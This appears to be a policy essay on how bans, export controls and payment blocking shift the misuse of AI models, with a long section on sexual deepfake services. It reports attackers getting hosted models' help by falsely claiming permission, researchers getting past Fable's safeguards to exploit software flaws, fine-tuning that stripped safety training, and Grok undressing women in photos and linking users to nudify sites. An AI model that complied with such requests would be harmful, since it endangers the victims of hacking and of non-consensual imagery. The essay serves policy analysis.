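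The attackers Talos observed rarely needed elaborate tricks to get help from a model with safeguards. Most of the time they claimed to have permission, and the model complied. A hacker who can get that help from a hosted model has little reason to rent a server and set up another one. The small number of known moves to open-weight models may therefore mean that enforcement has been too weak to push many people out. More might leave if providers checked claims of permission properly, but cases from a period of easy access can't show how many.

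The result also depends on who collects the evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI publish cases involving their own models, which makes hosted models look common. Security companies learn most from attackers who leave files on a machine that somebody later examines. A careful criminal running an open-weight model at home appears in neither set of cases.

### Pushed out or drawn away

Even a clear rise in criminals' use of open-weight models would not show that bans had caused it, because more attackers are using AI of every kind. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that in late 2025 attackers increasingly used AI to research targets, deceive victims and develop malicious software. As a hypothetical example, if the number of criminals using AI rose from 1,000 to 3,000 from one year to the next, and a tenth of them used open-weight models in both years, open-weight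 use would triple without anyone switching from a closed model.

Price is another explanation. On the tasks that both models always solved, V4-Pro cost about one forty-fifth as much as Opus 4.5. That difference could attract someone running agents against hundreds of companies even if Anthropic had never closed an account. Privacy also attracts users, since law firms handling confidential files and extortionists holding stolen ones both have reason to prefer a model that sends nothing to its developer.

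A provider loses its ability to stop users once they move to open-weight models, but the best response depends on why they move. If bans drive them away, the provider could ban fewer users and monitor more of them instead, which would keep some from leaving. If they leave for lower prices, leniency won't keep them, and the provider might as well ban them before they go.

Recovered working directories like the one OALABS examined could help show whether blocking pushed a user to a local model, because files carry dates. If the user installed the model within days after a refusal or ban, that would suggest a push. If they installed it before any refusal, that would suggest they were motivated by price, privacy or curiosity. Researchers could also look for a jump in downloads after a provider suddenly tightened its safeguards. Anthropic did so on 1 July 2026, when it returned Fable 5 to the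 public with a classifier that blocked more harmless requests. But Moonshot had promised to release K3's weights at the end of the same month, so any jump would have had two possible causes.

### Nineteen days without Fable

Lawful users faced a much more abrupt test that June. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cyber defenders. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order gave no specific details of the security concern.

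The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, so accounts of its terms come from Anthropic and lawyers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person anywhere access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes' notice and no reliable way to check its users' nationality in that time. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

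Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the cause of the order. Researchers at Amazon had got past Fable's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same exploitation task to eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and all of them could do it. Anthropic had reason to play down the problem, but if its test is right, the order kept very little from attackers, who could have got the same help from Moonshot, a Chinese developer that the order didn't bind.

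On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and some US organisations that defend critical infrastructure regained access to the model. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, after the public had been without it for 19 days. The new classifier blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also caused more refusals during routine programming.

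Mayer Brown considers the order's legal basis novel because the Commerce Department had long held that using software remotely was not an export. The order also relied on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, yet covered every foreigner. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn it. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau responsible for export controls, later told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

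Woodward and Rogoyski describe businesses whose automated work stopped mid-task, and report that the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be cut off overnight. They compare the situation with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the power to deny the service afterward. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, although Europe was an ally and had never lost the signal in a crisis. The order damaged durability, one of the five conditions, because it gave lawful users a reason to depend less on American models.

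Most countries can't train a substitute for the leading models, because the cost of a leading model at least doubles each year and two countries control about 90% of the computing power involved. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend combining several precautions, including negotiating guarantees of access with the producing states, running models on domestic computers, and keeping open-weight models in reserve. But the best open models are Chinese, so Beijing could stop its companies publishing new ones, and Washington might forbid their use. A country would keep any model it had already downloaded, though that model would fall behind as the leading ones improved.

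There is little sign that many customers moved in June. Anthropic's other models kept working, so the easiest replacement for Fable was Opus 4.8 or an OpenAI model, and a customer who expected the order to be temporary could wait. Chinese models took the lead in weekly usage on the aggregator OpenRouter in late April, well before the order, so the order may have prolonged their lead but can't have caused it. Governments and large firms change suppliers slowly, so the effect on their purchases may take years to appear.

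### The July dispute over open weights

Kimi K3 appeared two weeks after Fable's return and performed close to the level of the leading American models. Fortune (2026) reports that officials in Washington were debating whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models. Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling an American model.

On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026), a letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights. It had 25 signatories at first. Microsoft and Meta backed it, Google and OpenAI joined within days, and by early August Willison (2026) was reporting 235. The letter points out that open-source software now supports most of the internet and serves the US military. It argues that open-weight models would spread knowledge in the same way, strengthen competition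 and extend American leadership. In the version that Microsoft published, the signatories accept that unlawful copying from closed models is a legitimate concern, but they want targeted legal and commercial remedies instead of sweeping limits on a useful technique.

Anthropic was the only leading American developer that declined to sign. Critics accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business, which depends on selling access to models that nobody can download. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Amodei denied wanting a ban. In Anthropic's position, published on 27 July, he called instead for keeping powerful chips from authoritarian governments, stopping industrial-scale distillation, and safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He argued that attackers may have a lasting advantage in biology, since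 a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly while a defence against it would take years.

The accusation of self-interest has some merit, but it also applies to the other side. Nvidia earns money on a chip no matter whose model it runs, and free models give more people a reason to buy chips. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) notes that Google and OpenAI sell closed models, as Anthropic does. Their signatures therefore suggest that not every closed developer wants to suppress open rivals. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, asked whether that support was genuine. Signing a letter to Washington took little effort and didn't oblige either company to publish its best models. These motives don't determine whether a particular model is dangerous, but testing can at least partly answer that question.

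Much of the disagreement is about what a testing requirement would do in practice. The developer of a hosted model can cite classifiers, monitoring and user bans as reasons to release it. With an open-weight model, testers would have to assume that some users will remove the safeguards. A strict test would therefore stop developers from releasing the weights of some models while still letting them sell access to the same models. Supporters would say this accurately reflects the risk, but to an open-weight developer it would look much like the ban that Amodei says he doesn't want.

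In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's concerns about hacking credible but thinks restrictions may favour large companies and won't stop sophisticated attackers. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objects to creating any regulatory agency for AI. In Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he compares such an agency to the American offices that issue driving licences. He predicts that models would wait in long queues for approval and that China would gain an advantage by not adopting the same constraints.

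Restricting the use of Chinese models inside the United States would do even less to prevent misuse, because an extortionist would keep the downloaded copy. American companies would obey and lose a cheap tool.

### Gomes's argument, step by step

Gomes makes the most developed case that restriction drives AI use out of sight. He argues that limiting access without providing a supervised alternative can reduce what authorities see by more than it reduces risk. He doesn't claim that open-weight models are safe or that restrictions never work. Each step in his argument needs separate support.

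He first argues that no single country can contain model weights, because they are files that people everywhere can copy. He compares them to strong encryption, which the United States tried and failed to keep from spreading abroad in the 1990s. The argument is convincing for models that are already public but less so for unreleased ones, because only a few organisations can train a leading model, and a government can still influence those within its reach before they publish.

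Gomes argues that people who lose access will look for it elsewhere, through smuggled chips, foreign providers or tools their employers forbid. Some certainly do, but his evidence doesn't show what share, and the effect of blocking access depends on that share. Most of the PayPal customers of vDOS, a DDoS-for-hire service, never came back when it could offer them only Bitcoin.

Gomes then says that the places users move to have less oversight. Whether that is true depends on which kind of model the user has lost access to. Someone who leaves Claude for a model on a private machine disappears from every provider's records. But Gomes is mainly concerned with restrictions on open-weight models, and he predicts that, among other effects, these will lead people to send their data to foreign companies' hosted models instead. Those users would become more visible because a provider would now process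 their requests, though perhaps one that would never help a Western police force.

Fourth, he argues that restricting weights doesn't address the real weakness. Researchers have cheaply undone safety training in an open model from Meta and in a hosted one from OpenAI, which was possible because OpenAI let customers adjust its model with their own examples. Both kinds of model therefore share the weakness, but OpenAI can respond by screening the examples, watching what customers do with the altered model and withdrawing it. Meta can do none of this for a copy on someone else's computer.

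Restriction can be worthwhile even when it reduces a provider's visibility into misuse. In the displacement formula's first example, a provider's action cut total harm by 23%, while 22% of the remaining harm moved out of its sight. Victims would presumably accept that trade-off. Visibility is useful only when somebody recognises the misuse and acts on it, and most of the people a provider can see are doing nothing wrong. However, investigators who lose sight of a group also lose the chance to warn its next victims, which the formula doesn't count.

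As a remedy, Gomes suggests monitored cloud services with subsidised access, and eventually chips that can prove what they have been used for. He accepts that people who specifically want to evade oversight would still leave. The supervised services would therefore mainly keep lawful users, such as a university in a country without advanced chips. That could still help enforcement a little, because small compute providers with fewer honest customers would have fewer jobs to examine. It would not help with models run on private computers, which nobody examines.

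He also warns that governments could use controls built into chips against inconvenient research or commercial rivals. He proposes requiring several parties to approve any shutdown and having rules expire unless renewed. These protections would make the system slower to use in an emergency and depend on rival states agreeing to share control.

Özcan and colleagues propose another alternative, in which developers decide how openly to release a model based on tests of its risks. Restrictions would then apply before publication, when they can still work. However, they acknowledge that if one company considers a model too dangerous to publish, another can release a similar one with hardly any checks.

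### What a few months are worth

The opposing view accepts that open models will catch up and holds that the months before they do are worth having. AISI describes the lag as a window in which defenders with the strongest hosted models can prepare. Its value depends on how much repair work they finish. Suppose that a new hosted model reveals 2,000 flaws in widely used software, and that open-weight models will be able to find the same flaws after the lag (the numbers are illustrative):

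| Flaws fixed per week | Fixed within a 4-month lag | Fixed within a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 340 (17%) | 600 (30%) |
| 100 | 1,700 (85%) | 2,000 (100%) |

Slow defenders still have most of the flaws open when attackers catch up, whichever lag applies. Fixing 100 flaws a week instead of 20 does far more good than three extra months. A fix also protects only the people who install it, and Woodward and Rogoyski note that AI-run attacks have so far exploited familiar failings such as unpatched systems and default passwords. A hospital with old equipment and no security staff may gain almost nothing from the lag.

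Defenders also need access to the strong model while its lead lasts, and the June order took some of that access away. The US organisations that regained Mythos 5 on 26 June had lost two weeks of access, about a ninth of a four-month lead. On 30 June, Anthropic was still arranging access for other partners, including those abroad. Its older models remained available, which limited the damage. Still, a government that wants to use the lead for defence has to restrict attackers without shutting out defenders.

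Delay has a second benefit that doesn't depend on repairs. If a group that would have robbed ten companies a month has to wait five months for a good enough model, about 50 companies avoid being robbed, even if the group then works at full strength. The benefit continues as long as open models stay behind, because attackers are always using an older generation. But harm can still grow while the lag stays the same, because each older generation is better than the last. An open-weight model five months behind in 2027 may be far more dangerous than the best hosted model was when the group first wanted one.

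Relying on the lag is hardest to justify in biology. Software companies can fix a serious flaw in days, but Amodei expects preparing for an engineered pandemic to take years even if everything goes well. A seven-month lag would be enough to begin that work but not to finish it. If open-weight models became able to give expert help with a pandemic virus, the main protection would have to come before release, from a developer deciding not to publish the model or a government preventing its publication.

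## A hard case: sexual deepfake services

Sexual deepfakes are pictures or videos that show a real person, without their consent, naked or in a sexual scene that never took place. The open-weight lag has already ended for these images, because anyone can download an image model good enough to make them. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) cites reports from nearly 90 schools in 28 countries of pupils using AI to make sexual images of classmates.

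Companies that supply hosted models and advanced chips can do little about someone who makes sexual deepfakes at home on a mid-range gaming card that export controls don't cover. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counts almost 35,000 downloadable models built to reproduce particular people, downloaded just under 15 million times since November 2022. Of more than 2,000 examined closely, 96% targeted women.

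### Customers who can't make the images themselves

People without the skill or patience to run a model use "nudify" services, which are websites, apps and chat bots that turn a customer's photograph of someone into a fake nude. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) lists 181 such sites, which together had more than 40 million visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026, though that total probably counts a person once for each site they visited. Most services give away a few images and then charge, sometimes as little as $1 a picture.

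Many of these customers would struggle without the services. Medeiros and colleagues analysed 282,154 comments from 2025 on the anonymous message board 4chan, in threads where people who generate sexual deepfakes share results and advice. Only 62 of the 17,702 requests for an image received one. The researchers' software will have missed some replies, but people who couldn't make an image apparently had little chance of getting one there. Some people learned to make the images themselves. Among users who posted under a name, 71 began sharing their own images during the study, and 40 of them had earlier exchanged messages with someone who gave technical advice.

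Customers therefore depend on these services, but people who can make deepfakes at home do not. A clear guide or an easier program can let a customer make them at home too.

The services in turn rely on ordinary companies. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, examined 85 of them for Indicator's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*. The table combines its results with the institute's:

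| What a service needs | Who supplies it |
|---|---|
| Web hosting and delivery | Cloudflare for 104 of 181 sites; Amazon or Cloudflare for 62 of Indicator's 85 |
| A domain name | The registrar Namecheap for 65 of 181 sites |
| Customer sign-in | Google for 53 of 85 sites |
| Card payments | Square, Stripe and PayPal each appeared on 20 to 39 of 181 sites, but the institute didn't confirm that they took payments |

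These counts measure how many sites one company could disrupt, but not how long the disruption would last. The institute notes that operators can quickly rebuild a site with another provider. Its closer study of 28 busy sites found at least 12 groups of domains that appeared to share an operator, so some operators already have another domain when they lose one.

### Services that advertise their purpose

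Sexual deepfake services are easier to detect than most AI misuse. A web host or card processor can see what a nudify site sells from its front page, while a model provider has to infer a hacker's intentions from requests that may look innocent. However, no company can detect an image that someone makes on their own computer.

Operators try to hide their purpose from the companies but not from customers. Patane's *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph*, a report for the network-analysis company Graphika, describes Facebook advertisements that hinted at undressing without mentioning it, and websites that concealed their content from automated checks. But some promotion was blatant. Between April 2025 and February 2026, about 45,000 accounts on X posted more than 74,000 advertisements for one service, each using one of 16 nearly fixed wordings. A simple text search would have found them, yet the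 network was still running when Patane wrote.

General photo editors and face-swapping apps are harder to judge because they have lawful uses and their descriptions may never mention nudity. In March 2026 the institute easily found nudify apps in both Apple's and Google's stores. By June the same searches found none. The stores had evidently dealt with apps that stated their purpose, but an editing app that doesn't advertise nudification can cause the same harm if it lacks safeguards.

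### Why companies act late

A web host earns little from any one nudify site and may never look at it. Meta has more reason to check, because it sells advertisements for these tools, which its own rules forbid. In June 2025 it sued a Hong Kong company behind one such tool. Yet Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reports at least 9,156 advertisements for 11 of these tools on Facebook and Instagram in the weeks after 10 September, and more than 25,000 over the year.

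Removing the advertisements might not have cut use much. The institute found that display advertising brought 2.7% of visits to the ten busiest sites and social media 3.6%, while about half of visitors came directly and a quarter through unpaid search results. Advertisements may account for more use than that, since someone who first arrives through one can later return directly.

Prosecutors have tried to strengthen companies' incentives. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudify sites in August 2024, and 47 state attorneys general asked payment firms in 2025 to cut off sellers. Publicity also seems to work. Apple and Google removed most of the nudify apps that the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, identified in January 2026. People had downloaded those apps more than 705 million times, though many may have wanted them for ordinary editing.

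Traffic doesn't yet show much effect. Ten leading sites that Indicator tracks received 4% more visits in October 2025 than six months earlier. Their traffic might have grown faster without the pressure, and the app-store removals came later.

### Grok

In one major scandal, the model provider itself produced the images. Grok, the chatbot that xAI built into X, could edit pictures that other people had posted. From late December 2025, large numbers of X users replied to women's photographs by asking Grok to undress or humiliate the women, and the results appeared publicly beneath the women's posts. xAI limited the feature to paying users on 9 January 2026, and on 14 January added safeguards against undressing people.

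The Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted more than 428,000 posts between November and the start of April asking Grok to change a woman's clothing or appearance. Most date from the two weeks or so before 11 January. There were still more than 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March, although Grok appeared to have stopped complying by then. The main effect of the 14 January safeguards was to make later requests fail. Requests had already peaked before that date, so fading news coverage probably explains part of the fall in their number.

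xAI needed no new technology to see the abuse, which took place in public on its own service. What it lacked until the outcry was sufficient reason to act. Its first measure, the paywall, left the feature available to anyone willing to pay.

Hosted models also matter more to this misuse than one might expect, given how easily people can run models at home. Grok accounted for 12.9% of the mentions of models in the 4chan comments, slightly more than the downloadable Stable Diffusion. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) likewise lists Grok and Meta AI among the tools that 4chan users linked to. An API ban or a better safeguard can stop people who use hosted models, at least until they find another tool. Patane found that Grok directed some X users to such tools. When they asked which app had undressed a woman, it named services and linked to them, though it refused when the institute asked directly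 for a list.

### After MrDeepfakes closed

MrDeepfakes was one of the best-known sites for sharing and commissioning sexual deepfakes, mainly of celebrities. It closed in early May 2025. According to NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025), a notice on its homepage read, "A critical service provider has terminated service permanently." The notice also cited lost data and didn't name the provider. A week before the closure, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish such images and requires platforms to remove them on request.

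Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, looked for the effect on three other forums. For each, they combined sections carrying other kinds of pornography into a comparison that had tracked the deepfake section before the events, and used it to estimate what would have happened without them:

| Section | Extra posts a week afterwards | Main doubt |
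|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes on forum A | 737 | The rise began in March, before both events |
| AI-generated images on forum B | 103 | The section also includes images of invented people |
| Requests on 4chan | 3,294 | An outage in April, and few comparison boards |

On forum B, sections for celebrities and for older kinds of fakes showed no significant change. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan section, 86% asked for a sexual fake, often of a girlfriend, colleague or classmate.

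The study provides strong evidence that the closure and the new law didn't stop the trade, but weaker evidence that they moved it. MrDeepfakes averaged only about 130 posts a week over roughly seven years, so its former users alone are unlikely to account for 737 extra posts on forum A. Better and cheaper image tools could have raised posting everywhere, and done so faster in deepfake sections than in comparison sections. The study also didn't subtract the activity that ended with MrDeepfakes, so it can't establish whether the closure raised or lowered total harm.

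### Civitai and the copies

Civitai, a site where people share image models, came under pressure from payment companies in the same months. On 23 April 2025 it banned several categories of sexual content and made images of real people harder to find. It still lost card payments from 23 May, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. That month it also banned models designed to reproduce real people, citing the payment companies and new laws.

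Users had started saving the models before the ban took effect. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes an organised effort to move more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, a much larger site for sharing AI models and tools. Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) found in *Monet* that a separate archive had also copied many harmful models from Civitai on 24 April, the day after the first rule change. In all, the archive still offered 997 harmful models that were no longer on Civitai.

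New uploads of harmful models to Civitai fell only from 451 in April to 446 in May. But that count covers every kind of model that sharing sites prohibit or restrict, including those that copy cartoon characters, and most of May had passed before the ban on models of real people. Only 935 of the 23,947 models that Wang and colleagues collected from eight sites reproduced real people. The upload counts are therefore weak evidence of whether people made fewer models of real people after the ban.

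On 4chan, mentions of models and related files rose in July and August. Medeiros and colleagues suggest that sharing may have moved there from Civitai, but their data begin on 9 June, after the ban, so they can't compare the rise with activity before it. One user complained that people now had to make private models and that models for two celebrities were impossible to find. The ban seems to have hindered newcomers more than people with saved copies, because newcomers have to know where to look.

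This evidence does not show that closures reduce abuse overall. Closures remove a convenient place to find images or models, and some casual users probably give up, but no study has counted victims before and after a closure. Counts of posts also miss images shown only to a few schoolmates.

### When companies ban sex instead of abuse

Payment companies recognise sexual content more easily than a lack of consent, so their rules also restrict lawful adult work. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that Civitai's April rules banned fetish images whether or not they depicted a real person. 404 Media's *Massive Creator Platform Fansly Bans Furries* reports that the creator platform Fansly later banned much erotic art of humanlike animals and blamed its payment processors.

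The payment company Stripe has blocked both too much and too little. In a survey by the Free Speech Coalition, the adult industry's trade association, nearly a quarter of adult workers and businesses said Stripe had banned them. The association has an interest in the result, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. But 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* found that Stripe was meanwhile handling payments for AI sites that people used to make sexual images of others without consent. A rule about consent would fit the harm better. Payment firms could require a site to verify that the person pictured has agreed, as long as the site didn't keep performers' identity documents, which hackers could steal.

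### Payments that look ordinary

Payment blocking may also be becoming less effective. When PayPal cut off the booters, many customers wouldn't learn to use Bitcoin. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found nudify sites where customers still pay by card, without any extra effort, and an intermediary converts the payment into cryptocurrency. The card company may not know what the money was for.

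Other services accept Telegram Stars, the messaging app's internal currency, which customers can buy through Apple's and Google's stores. This avoids the usual card checks, but Apple and Google already forbid apps of this kind and could press Telegram to stop the sales. The companies that convert card payments also depend on banks and card networks. How long payment restrictions remain effective therefore depends on whether enforcers pursue each new intermediary. These restrictions can't stop people from using the archived models, which need no further payment.

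Britain has gone beyond payment rules and made it a crime to supply nudification tools, under an act that became law on 29 April 2026. Four weeks earlier, 163 of the institute's 181 sites were accessible from Britain. Operators may be hard to prosecute because none of the 14 companies the institute identified behind the sites was registered in a single country with transparent ownership.

The people who make the images are sometimes much easier to find. Kraakman's first test for gatekeeper enforcement was that no practicable penalty would deter the wrongdoer directly. An anonymous extortionist abroad fits that test better than a pupil who circulates a fake nude of a classmate. Since 6 February 2026, creating such an image of an adult without consent, or asking someone else to, has been a crime in its own right under British law. The police can enforce this law against someone who used a model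 at home, provided the victim learns of the image and can show who made it.
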